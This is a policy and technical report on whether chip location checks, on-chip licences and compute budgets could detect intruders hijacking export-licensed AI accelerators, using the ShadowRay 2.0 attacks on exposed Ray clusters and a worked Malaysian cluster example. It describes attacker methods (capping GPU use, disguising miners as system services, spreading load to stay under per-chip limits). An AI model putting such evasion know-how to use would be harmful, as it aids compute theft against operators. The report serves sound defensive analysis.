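# Can Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms Detect Hijacked Use of Licensed AI Chips?

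## Licensed chips, hijacked use and what detection requires

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. A typical server holds eight accelerators together with an ordinary processor, memory and a network connection, and a data centre joins hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster. Users submit a job, which is a program with a request for a certain number of accelerators. Software called the scheduler then chooses free machines, starts the program on them and releases them when it finishes.

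An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient, often with conditions on what happens to them afterwards. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China and some other countries since 2022. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. It extended the licence requirement to advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exports to buyers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to some reporting. In this report, a licensed chip is an accelerator that its operator holds lawfully, in a place and for an end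 user approved under such rules. The operator is the company that owns or runs the chips, as distinct from its customers.

### What hardware-enabled mechanisms are for

A licence settles where a chip may go at the time of sale, but not whether it stays there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists abilities that export controls assume but don't provide: verifying the end user after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted parties from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud or by pooling weaker chips. The paper presents hardware-enabled mechanisms as a way to fill this gap.

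A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security function in or beside an AI chip that reports on the chip or restricts its use for a policy purpose. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, sort the main proposals into four kinds. Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. Offline licensing makes a chip depend on a cryptographic permission that runs out after a set amount of work. Verifiable cluster configuration establishes how many chips share fast connections, which matters because training the largest models takes many connected chips. Verifiable training and inference would produce signed statements about the work itself, such as its size or running time. Some of these mechanisms would need new chip designs, while others could be added by updating firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. They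 may be built into network cards or switches as well as AI chips.

Smuggling is the main reason for the current political interest. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which amounts to the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also targets smuggling and calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Nvidia gave smuggling and diversion as its reason when it announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

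In all of these proposals, the chip's holder is the suspect. O'Gara and colleagues put tamper resistance near the top of their open problems because a smuggler has physical possession of the chip and can open it, probe it or feed it false signals. In a hijacking, the holder is an honest victim, and the attacker may be on another continent and never touch the hardware, so anti-tamper enclosures do little to stop them. But the operator of hijacked chips wants to help defenders, an advantage that smuggling inspectors lack.

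### Hijacked use and its neighbours

Hijacked use means running work on someone else's chip without the operator's permission, while the chip stays where it is. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists a similar technique as "Compute Hijacking" and includes under it a campaign that mined cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs. Three other kinds of misuse are easy to confuse with hijacked use, and each leaves evidence in a different place.

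Smuggling leaves a physical trace because the chips move. In March 2026, US prosecutors filed a complaint about an intermediary company that bought some $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the complaint alleges that about $510 million of the equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that the accused set up replica servers to deceive inspectors. If so, they needed replicas because the real servers were missing. Hijacking leaves the chips in place, so an inspector could count every chip, check every serial number and find nothing wrong.

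Renting through a front company is closer to hijacking, because in both cases the chip stays in place and an outsider uses it over the network. Some Chinese firms rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The November 2026 rule restricts part of that trade by requiring a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The unit is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The control also covers access through an intermediary and can apply to chips already installed if their use changes, according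 to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The front company, unlike the intruder, has the operator's permission to use the chips. The operator accepted it as a customer and bills it, but has been deceived about who is behind it. Better checks on customers' ownership might expose a front company, but they can't catch an intruder, who never applies to become a customer. The rule's wording also fits hijacking badly. It refers to computing power that a data centre "provides" and to what an exporter knows, and it is hard to see how the victim of a break-in provides anything. An earlier US rule on chip sales to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) in January 2026, comes closer. One of its licence conditions requires the recipient to "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access", though the method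 is still customer screening.

Misuse by the operator's own staff is the hardest case to distinguish from hijacking. If managers decide to run forbidden work, the operator has given permission, so this breaches the licence but is not a hijack. If a single engineer runs private jobs on spare machines at night, the operator has not agreed, and the measurements may look exactly as they would after a break-in. But the engineer has real credentials and may be the person who approves jobs or reads the alerts, so comparing the chips' activity with the company's own list of approved work could reveal nothing. An outside intruder is therefore easier to detect, and a mechanism that misses one is unlikely to catch the engineer.

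### Three levels of intruder

How much an intruder can hide depends on how much of the system the intruder controls.

- A job-level intruder can submit work through the normal interface, with a stolen password or key, or through a service that somebody left open to the internet. The scheduler treats the job like any other.
- A host-level intruder has full control of a server's operating system. This person can start programs that the scheduler has no entry for, rename them, and alter logs or monitoring software on that machine.
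- A management-level intruder controls the scheduler, the cloud accounts or the service that approves jobs, and so can manufacture the approval as well as run the work.

The levels describe what an intruder controls at a given moment, and intruders move up through them. A program submitted as a job can often take over a badly configured machine, which may hold keys to the cloud account.

### ShadowRay 2.0

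The best public record of this kind of attack on AI hardware involves Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines. By default, Ray accepts jobs without checking who sent them. The maintainers regard this as a design decision because Ray is meant to run inside a closed network, protected by whoever installs it. Security databases list the behaviour as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, according to The Hacker News. It remains unpatched because the maintainers dispute that it is a flaw. Many users expose Ray to the open internet anyway.

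A first wave of attacks on exposed Ray clusters ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second wave by different attackers, which their security company, Oligo, discovered in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers identified open clusters by sending Ray interfaces across the internet a small job that only contacted a server they were watching. They then sent a larger program that counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60 per cent of the total. They used Ray's own scheduling commands to start their software on every live machine in the cluster, so they could also reach machines with no internet connection.

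The payload was mostly cryptocurrency-mining software, which earns coins by solving computational puzzles. The attackers gave it the names of ordinary system services and had each machine fetch a fresh copy of their scripts every 15 minutes. They looked especially for clusters of Nvidia A100s, an older data-centre GPU. On one such cluster, the miner appears to have held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0 per cent GPU use. The attackers entered at job level and reached host level, where they added their own key for logging in as root, the account with full control of a machine. They also found database passwords and cloud credentials in the settings of running programs, which gave them some of what a management-level intruder needs. Wiz, another security company, describes the same sequence in its incident entry and lists cloud tokens among the things taken.

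The most widely repeated figure from this research is more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first wave. It counts servers that anyone can find by scanning. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that only a portion were vulnerable or compromised, and some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Nobody has published a total for hijacked GPU-hours. The individual cases are better evidence, since Oligo's researchers read the malicious scripts, the attackers' code repository and the job histories of compromised clusters. One cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would cost more than $3 million a year to rent. The account describes a 60 per cent cap meant to escape notice but also clusters running at 99 or 100 per cent of processor capacity, so the attackers evidently did not always apply the cap. Oligo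 sells protection against this kind of attack, so its descriptions call for more caution than its screenshots. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk at OWASP, a software-security non-profit, describes the campaign as still active and growing.

Lumelsky and Elbaz do not name the victims, so it is unknown whether any of them held chips under an export licence. That matters little here. The A100 is among the GPUs that investigators have traced along smuggling routes to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so the attackers were after the kind of hardware that export rules protect. The attackers mined cryptocurrency because it was profitable, but they could have trained or run an AI model instead, since Ray runs any program submitted to it.

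### The example cluster

Comparing mechanisms is easier if each is applied to the same hypothetical hijack. Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider holds 1,024 licensed accelerators in its approved data centre. On average, 60 per cent are busy with customers' jobs, leaving about 410 idle. An intruder runs 200 of the idle ones continuously for seven days, using 200 × 24 × 7 = 33,600 GPU-hours.

The stolen time is a fifth of the cluster's capacity for the week, and it raises the average load from 60 to about 79.5 per cent. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100 in the cloud at $3 to $4 an hour, which would make the stolen time worth between $100,000 and $135,000. No customer loses a machine, so none complains. This hypothetical intruder is more careful than some of the ShadowRay groups, which killed legitimate jobs to make room.

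The theft is also small by the standards of export control. If the accelerators were Nvidia H100s, each would have a total processing performance of about 15,800 (1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, times eight). Two hundred of them would total some 3.2 million, about a quarter of the 12 million at which the new data-centre rule begins to apply. A Chinese company that openly rented those 200 chips, in a data centre with no other such customers, would not by itself trigger that rule. A regulator might reasonably care less about this hijack than about a diverted shipment, but the operator would care a good deal, as would anyone worried about what an unknown party did with the 33,600 chip-hours.

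### Four conditions for detection

For any mechanism to detect this hijack, four things have to be true together:

1. The hijack changes something that the mechanism measures.
2. There is a record of authorised work with which to compare the measurement.
3. The intruder cannot rewrite the evidence.
4. Somebody receives the evidence and acts on it.

In the example, the chips' serial numbers, owner and address stay the same, but 200 accelerators that would otherwise have sat idle draw more power, run hotter, hold data in memory and send traffic over the network. Whether a mechanism can catch the intruder therefore depends first on whether it measures this activity or only the details that stay the same.

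The record in the second condition has to cover what someone authorised, not just what ran, because a job-level intruder leaves a normal entry in the scheduler's log. On the clusters that Oligo examined, Ray's job history listed the attackers' jobs alongside the owners' own. If the intruder used a stolen customer key, the entry would carry a real customer's name, and the discrepancy would be found only if someone asked that customer whether the job was theirs.

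The third condition matters most against a host-level intruder, because whoever controls the server also controls the monitoring software running on it. The intruder can stop that software or replace its output, and may be able to falsify the GPU's own readings. Evidence survives if it leaves the machine before the intruder arrives, or if it comes from equipment the intruder cannot reach, such as a power meter in the building.

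The ShadowRay campaign suggests that the fourth condition matters. The malicious jobs were visible on dashboards open to the internet, and one of the attackers' remote command lines stayed open for 22 hours. Yet the campaign may have gone on for more than a year before outside researchers at Oligo described it.

### A ceiling on any detector

The first condition has an exact form. Let x stand for whatever the mechanism reports over some period: a position, a signature, a week of power readings. Let P₀(x) be the probability of that report when the cluster is in honest use, and P₁(x) its probability when an intruder is at work. A detector is any rule that decides, for each possible report, whether to raise an alarm. Its true-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm during a hijack and its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm without one. Then, for every possible rule,

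true-alarm rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁) = ½ Σₓ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when no report could occur under both.

The gap between the two alarm rates is the sum of P₁(x) − P₀(x) over all the reports that trigger the alarm. This sum is largest when the alarm triggers on every report that is more likely under a hijack and on no others, so the best achievable gap is the sum of all the positive differences. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size, and each total is half the sum of the absolute values. Choosing at random in doubtful cases does no better, because a randomized rule is a mixture of fixed rules.

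A detector can separate hijacked weeks from honest ones only to the extent that the distribution of reports differs between them. If the distance between the two distributions is zero, every report is equally likely with or without an intruder, so any rule raises the alarm equally often in both cases. A rule that raises the alarm in one honest week out of twenty will also raise it in one hijacked week out of twenty, which is no better than raising it at random. Cleverer analysis cannot help, because the proof covers all rules. More frequent checks cannot help either, as long as the whole series of reports has the same distribution in both cases.

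Suppose the provider's average weekly load follows a bell curve around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an outside observer sees only that weekly figure. If a hijack shifts the curve up by 19.5 points, the total variation distance is about 0.67. The rule that attains this bound raises an alarm whenever load exceeds roughly 70 per cent. It catches about 84 per cent of hijacked weeks and gives a false alarm in 16 per cent of honest ones, or about eight a year. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the distance falls to 0.37. The bound is a ceiling, and an operator who tolerates false alarms in only one honest week out of a hundred would fall well short of it, catching the hijack about 35 per cent of the time in the steadier case.

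The second and third conditions both affect the distance between honest and hijacked use. Adding a trustworthy list of authorised jobs to the weekly load moves the distance towards one, because honest use should almost never show 814 busy accelerators against authorisations for 614. If the intruder can edit the readings, the distance can fall back to zero, because the intruder will supply the reports that an honest week would have produced. Even an intruder who cannot edit the readings can influence P₁, for example by using fewer chips or by working at hours when customers are busy. The bound does not cover the fourth condition, because it applies only up to the alarm.

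Using the formula with real numbers requires measurements of both distributions, which are scarce. Ansari points out that no published study gives false-positive rates even for recognising AI training from power consumption, which is simpler than determining whose training it is.

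## Location verification

In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require location verification for advanced AI chips, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at as little as $200 and warns that the signal may not be reliable inside a data centre. The paper recommends timing messages instead.

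### From a delay to a distance

The timing method needs landmark servers, which are ordinary computers whose positions the verifier already knows. A landmark sends the chip a random number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key from its manufacturer and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and because only the chip holds the key, a computer closer to the landmark can't answer in its place.

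The time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

If a landmark is a distance d from the chip and the signal can travel no faster than v, the round trip takes at least 2d/v. A measured round-trip time of t therefore means that the chip is at most vt/2 away. Indirect cables, busy network switches and the time the chip needs to sign all make t longer, which raises this limit. A fast reply can prove that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

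Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after querying it, or 3 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in a vacuum, so the chip is within about 600 km if the signal travelled through fibre, and within 900 km even at the vacuum speed. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre and more than 13 at the vacuum speed, so the chip is not in China. It could still be outside Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away and the 900 km circle reaches roughly as far as Jakarta.

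A working system would need multiple landmarks and repeated messages. A later design document with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the delay caused by temporary congestion. The landmarks first measure delays among themselves over known distances, then fit a curve relating delay to maximum distance that holds for about 95 per cent of those measurements. The curve gives tighter distance limits than the speed of light does, but it is occasionally wrong. The chip should lie where the circles from several landmarks overlap, and the verifier flags it only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days.

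Most GPUs can't run the network exchange themselves, so the server's CPU has to handle it. The same document's design requires the CPU to pass on signed messages without being able to produce them.

An adversary can cheat in two main ways. IAPS describes one who uses dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, to make a distant chip answer sooner than the calibrated curve predicts. The chip still cannot answer faster than the speed of light allows. The more serious attack is to extract the chip's key, which would let someone make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security issue. To avoid relying on keys, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by its hardware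 characteristics, and report up to 100 per cent correct re-identification in small-scale tests. Both attacks help someone hide that they have moved a chip, which a hijacker has no need to do.

### Accuracy and cost

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, with landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a cloud computing service. This is good evidence that existing chips can prove their identity to ordinary rented servers. Transformer gives no accuracy figure for the test, so the claims about precision depend on other work.

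IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods between about 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. The design document cites studies that came within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks, and similar results in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense networks, which favour the method, and the document says that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing. For export control, 100 km is usually enough, but it leaves less margin for error near a border with a restricted country, where the document recommends more landmarks or an authenticated satellite signal.

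TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes a version that Nvidia has built. The optional software update, first planned for the Blackwell generation, estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between it and Nvidia's servers.

Cost estimates vary with what they include. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, would cost less. All of these sums are small compared with the price of the chips.

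The most detailed comparison of costs comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating a method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET nevertheless concludes that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

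The result comes from a model, so it depends on the ranges the researchers chose for unknowns such as the amount of smuggling. For hijacking, though, the measure of success matters more than these assumptions, because the simulations count diverted chips. A hijacked chip hasn't been diverted, so finding one would not raise either method's score.

### Inspections and declarations

An inspector who visits a data centre can gather evidence that a ping can't provide, for example by opening a rack or questioning the staff. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* recommends random visits in which auditors count the servers and examine a few of them closely. It estimates that 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about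 $3,000 a visit.

Six months is a reasonable time in which to notice a missing server, because the server will still be missing, but a hijack may be over in a week. At the average rate of 70 visits a month per million chips, an inspector would visit the example cluster of 1,024 accelerators about once every 14 months, and the chance of a visit during a week-long hijack is under 2 per cent. In practice the chance would be even lower, since the proposal sends inspectors more often to bigger sites. An inspector who did arrive that week would catch the intruder only by comparing the list of approved jobs with what the machines were doing, which is an audit of use rather than of location.

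An operator's declarations are weaker evidence against a smuggler, who can lie. CSET's researchers found that inventory software and video inspections, which depend more on the holder's honesty, fell short on security. In a hijacking the operator is honest, but its declarations still don't help much. The Malaysian provider would declare that its chips are in the approved building and that only its customers use them. The first statement is true, but the second is false, although the provider believes it.

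Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its end user and end use. The hijack leaves the answer to the location check correct but makes the answers to the other two wrong.

### The example cluster

If the example cluster is near Kuala Lumpur and the Singapore landmark pings every chip once a day, each chip returns a valid signature after about 6 milliseconds in an ordinary week. In the hijacked week, the 200 chips that the intruder is using return valid signatures from the same keys after about the same delay.

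The total variation distance between the two weeks' reports is therefore zero, so no alarm rule can distinguish them. Adding landmarks would only narrow the estimated area around the data centre.

A hijack could in principle delay a server's replies, because a busy server may answer a little more slowly than an idle one. An extra 0.2 milliseconds would add 20 km to the estimated distance at fibre speed. But keeping the fastest of 20 replies removes much of this effect, and customers' jobs on the other 614 chips slow their servers in the same way. At most, the delay would be a crude sign that a chip is busy, which the operator can read directly from the chip.

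The other conditions for detection hardly matter here. A location system keeps a registry of chips, owners and expected places, but no list of authorised work. Its evidence is hard to forge, since even a host-level intruder, who controls the processor that relays the messages, can't sign a reply. But this intruder has no reason to forge one, because the true reply is harmless to them. The reports go to a regulator or chipmaker looking for chips in the wrong country, who would have no reason to contact the operator.

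Supporters of the method present this limitation as a virtue. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tells chip owners that the check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". If so, it can't reveal an intruder's program either. To detect hijacking, a location check would also have to collect data about the chip's work, which would give up some of the privacy that makes such checks acceptable to customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects some data of this kind, recording power and temperature as well as network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). Power and temperature may well change during a hijack, but they are not evidence of location.

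### Missed check-ins, stolen servers and distant intruders

An intruder might disrupt the location check by accident. The reporting software runs on the server, so an intruder with host-level access can stop it. Some ShadowRay groups killed other programs to free up machines, and an intruder doing the same could stop the reporting software without noticing. Changes to the server's firewall could also block communication with the landmark. The chip would then miss its check-in, and the verifier would finally see something unusual.

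Chips miss check-ins for many ordinary reasons, such as server restarts, part replacements and network failures. According to the design document, standard firewalls usually block incoming pings unless the owner makes an exception, so a routine security update could stop every chip in a building from responding.

A single missed check-in is weak evidence of hijacking, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose a server has a 2 per cent chance of going silent in any week for innocent reasons and a 0.1 per cent chance of being under an intruder's control, and that one intruder in ten stops the reporting software. About 0.6 per cent of silent servers, or one in 170, would then be hijacked. That is about six times the rate among all servers, but a fault would still be a far more likely explanation for the silence.

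It would deserve more attention if many machines stopped reporting. If the provider's chips sit eight to a server, the intruder's 200 fill 25 of its 128 servers, and losing reports from all 25 would bring an engineer to investigate. The engineer might well find the intruder's program, but only by examining the machines, since a failed network switch or a bad firewall rule could produce the same pattern. A careful intruder would leave the reporting software alone, especially if the chip slows down or stops after a failed check, as some proposals envisage, because the intruder would then lose computing power too.

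Location verification can detect the physical theft of a server, which differs from hijacking because the chip moves. If thieves take a server from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan and switch it on, it can no longer respond to Singapore within 6 milliseconds. If they keep it offline, it misses every check-in. A move across town is harder to detect, because 10 km of fibre adds only 0.1 milliseconds to the round trip, well within the system's margin of error. However, the operator would notice that the server was missing.

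The landmark times only the path between itself and the chip, so it doesn't reveal where an intruder is if the intruder's commands arrive by another path, possibly from Shenzhen. The verifier could correctly certify every day that the chips are in Malaysia while their output goes to China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection about customers, noting that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

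Timing responses from users as well as chips would not solve this. The method works on a chip because the secret key is hard to remove from it, so proof that the key is nearby is proof that the chip is nearby. A stolen password is not tied to a device, so an intruder in Shenzhen can rent a server in Kuala Lumpur, log in from there and appear to be a local customer.

### What the method achieves against diversion

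Proponents can fairly reply that they built location verification to catch diverted chips, not to defend against break-ins. The design document treats an adversary's use of cloud chips in permitted countries as out of scope and leaves it to other enforcement measures.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had taken chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

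The location check is effective against diversion because a smuggler has no safe way to respond to it. If the chip answers normally, the delay shows that it is no longer close to where it should be. Slowing the answer only enlarges the area where the chip could be, and Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an implausibly large area would itself be a sign of tampering that companies should report. A chip that stops answering is flagged for investigation, and its silence is stronger evidence of diversion than of hijacking, since a smuggler has a strong motive to keep it from answering. A smuggler could still extract the key, but this takes specialised tools and adds to the cost of every smuggled chip.

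Location verification produces leads that somebody still has to follow up, and AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as badly short of money for that work. CSET's researchers likewise expect location checks to help by pointing investigators to suspicious chips and making smuggling more expensive, but they say nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

Location checks could also support later checks on use. Scher and Thiergart's scheme for verifying international agreements begins by locating the chips, because a verifier can't account for the activity of hardware it doesn't know exists. For the example cluster, this step would establish that the approved data centre holds 1,024 accelerators, which together provide 172,032 chip-hours a week. Someone would then have to match those hours to approved jobs to find the intruder's 33,600.

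## On-chip licensing

Location verification can show that a chip has left its approved place, but it does not stop the chip from working. Supporters of on-chip licensing want a way to stop it. An on-chip licence, which is separate from the legal export licence, is a signed permission that the chip checks before it runs, or before it runs at full speed.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed computer chips, wants to make the check compulsory. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he originally planned two sets of rules, one to track exported chips and one to prevent unlicensed chips from booting, and that the second would be more complex to implement. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. According to the news site Infobae, he intends to introduce a stricter bill in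 2027 requiring every advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. How much this would help against hijacking depends on what the licence covers.

### How a chip checks a licence

Researchers call most of these designs offline licensing, because a chip can check its licence without a network connection. O'Gara and colleagues break the mechanism into a licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttle that limits the chip when it has no valid licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the fullest design. It would need only a firmware update on chips that already have certain common security features, as Nvidia's H100 appears to.

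In this design a licence is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that the chip may run, and the licence's own serial number. The issuer, normally a regulator, signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it goes through these steps:

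1. It looks for a stored licence and checks the signature with the issuer's public key.
2. It compares the identity number in the licence with its own, so that nobody can unlock thousands of chips with one licence.
3. It checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible figure.
4. It stores the serial number permanently and adds the allowance to its meter.
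5. It runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops, and it does no more work until it has a new licence.

The serial-number check prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It works only if the owner can't restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, so Petrie suggests recording the number in eFuses, which a chip can blow but never repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare, which would push the issuer towards a few large licences instead of many small ones. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and run only on a licence that the issuer has signed for that number.

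Petrie's sample licence expires after 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would reach in a little under seven days. Setting a fixed expiry date instead would require a clock inside the chip that the owner couldn't turn back.

A chip built to Petrie's design does no computation without a valid licence. Ansari describes a less strict scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance. Intel already sells a similar scheme, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

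Firmware is a single point of failure that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might break. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into the chip's circuits. Each block controls a small but necessary function, such as addition or data routing, and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ansari rates such off-switches as still needing research and development. Petrie designed them against a well-funded group that secretly tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more, whereas a hijacker uses chips that the operator has already unlocked.

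### Licences for a device or a period

A device licence is tied only to the chip's identity. In the example cluster, all 1,024 accelerators hold genuine licences for their own identity numbers, and these licences remain valid when the intruder's program starts on 200 of the chips. The licence file contains no information about who submitted the program, so even an intruder with only job-level access passes the check without noticing it.

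A time licence adds an expiry date. The Malaysian provider might renew every 30 days, and the issuer would receive the same 1,024 requests a month with or without the intruder. For both kinds of licence, honest and hijacked reports have the same distribution, so the issuer cannot detect hijacking from the reports alone.

A licence that counts clock cycles may work much like a time licence. Petrie chose cycles because they closely track the time a chip is in use, and because the design aims only to switch chips on or off. If the clock keeps running while a chip waits for work, an idle chip uses up its licence, and a hijack of idle chips adds little to the count. A licence check doesn't have to tell one type of work from another, as hijack detection does, so Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021.

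### A budget of computation

A compute budget is more promising because the intruder's work uses it up. Suppose the meter counts only the hours a chip is working, and a single licence covers the whole example cluster for 30 days.

| | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (1,024 × 24 × 30) | 737,280 | 100% |
| Licensed allowance | 479,232 | 65% |
| Honest use | 442,368 | 60% |
| Unused allowance | 36,864 | 5% |
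| Seven-day hijack | 33,600 | 4.6% |

The hijack fits within the unused allowance, leaving 3,264 GPU-hours. The provider ends the month having used 99 per cent of its budget instead of the usual 92. This breaks no rule, so no chip stops and the issuer receives no alarm.

If the intruder stayed all month, the 200 chips would add 4,800 GPU-hours a day to the customers' 14,746. The budget would run out after 24.5 days, every chip in the cluster would stop, and customers would lose about 80,800 GPU-hours of work by the end of the month. Somebody would certainly investigate, but the meter couldn't show the cause, because the budget would run out at the same moment if customers had simply been busier and filled 79.5 per cent of capacity.

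A smaller margin would catch shorter hijacks, but it would also stop honest operators more often. If the provider's weekly load varies independently from week to week around 60 per cent, with the standard deviation of 10 points assumed earlier, the monthly average has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. Honest use would then exceed a 65 per cent allowance in roughly one month out of seven. To keep accidental shutdowns to one month in a hundred, the provider would need an allowance of about 71 per cent. This would leave about 83,000 GPU-hours unused, almost two and a half times the amount used in the seven-day theft.

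A warning could have a lower threshold than a shutdown, since a false warning leads only to an enquiry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes automated checks that would flag computing hours above what a project has declared. But the seven-day hijack raises the month's total by 4.6 points, slightly less than one standard deviation of the total under honest use, so the month would look much like a busy one.

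Petrie's licences bind one chip each, which makes hijacked use harder to hide. With the same 65 per cent margin, each chip would get 468 hours for the month. If the scheduler spread customers' work evenly, each chip would use 432 of them, leaving 36 spare. An intruder who ran the same 200 chips for seven days would use 168 hours on each, and those chips would run out of licensed hours before the month ended. But an intruder who spread the same 33,600 GPU-hours over all 1,024 chips would use only about 33 on each and stay within every chip's limit.

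The meter's unit also affects which workloads it registers. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates, including floating-point operations, integer operations, data transferred to memory and energy. Cryptocurrency mining relies mostly on integer arithmetic, so a licence that counted only floating-point operations, the usual measure of AI training, would barely register the kind of mining that the ShadowRay attackers ran.

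### Licences for a particular job

Some proposals would restrict the kind of work a chip can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that firmware could block training or inference (running a finished model) unless it is explicitly authorised. On a cluster licensed only for inference, this might stop an intruder from training a model but not from running one.

A job licence would be narrower still, because the chip would run only one approved program, identified by a digital fingerprint in the licence. Ansari describes proposals under which several parties would have to sign a large training run before it began, but rates the idea as speculative because no prototype exists. It is unclear how much delay signing would add, or what should happen if a party doesn't respond.

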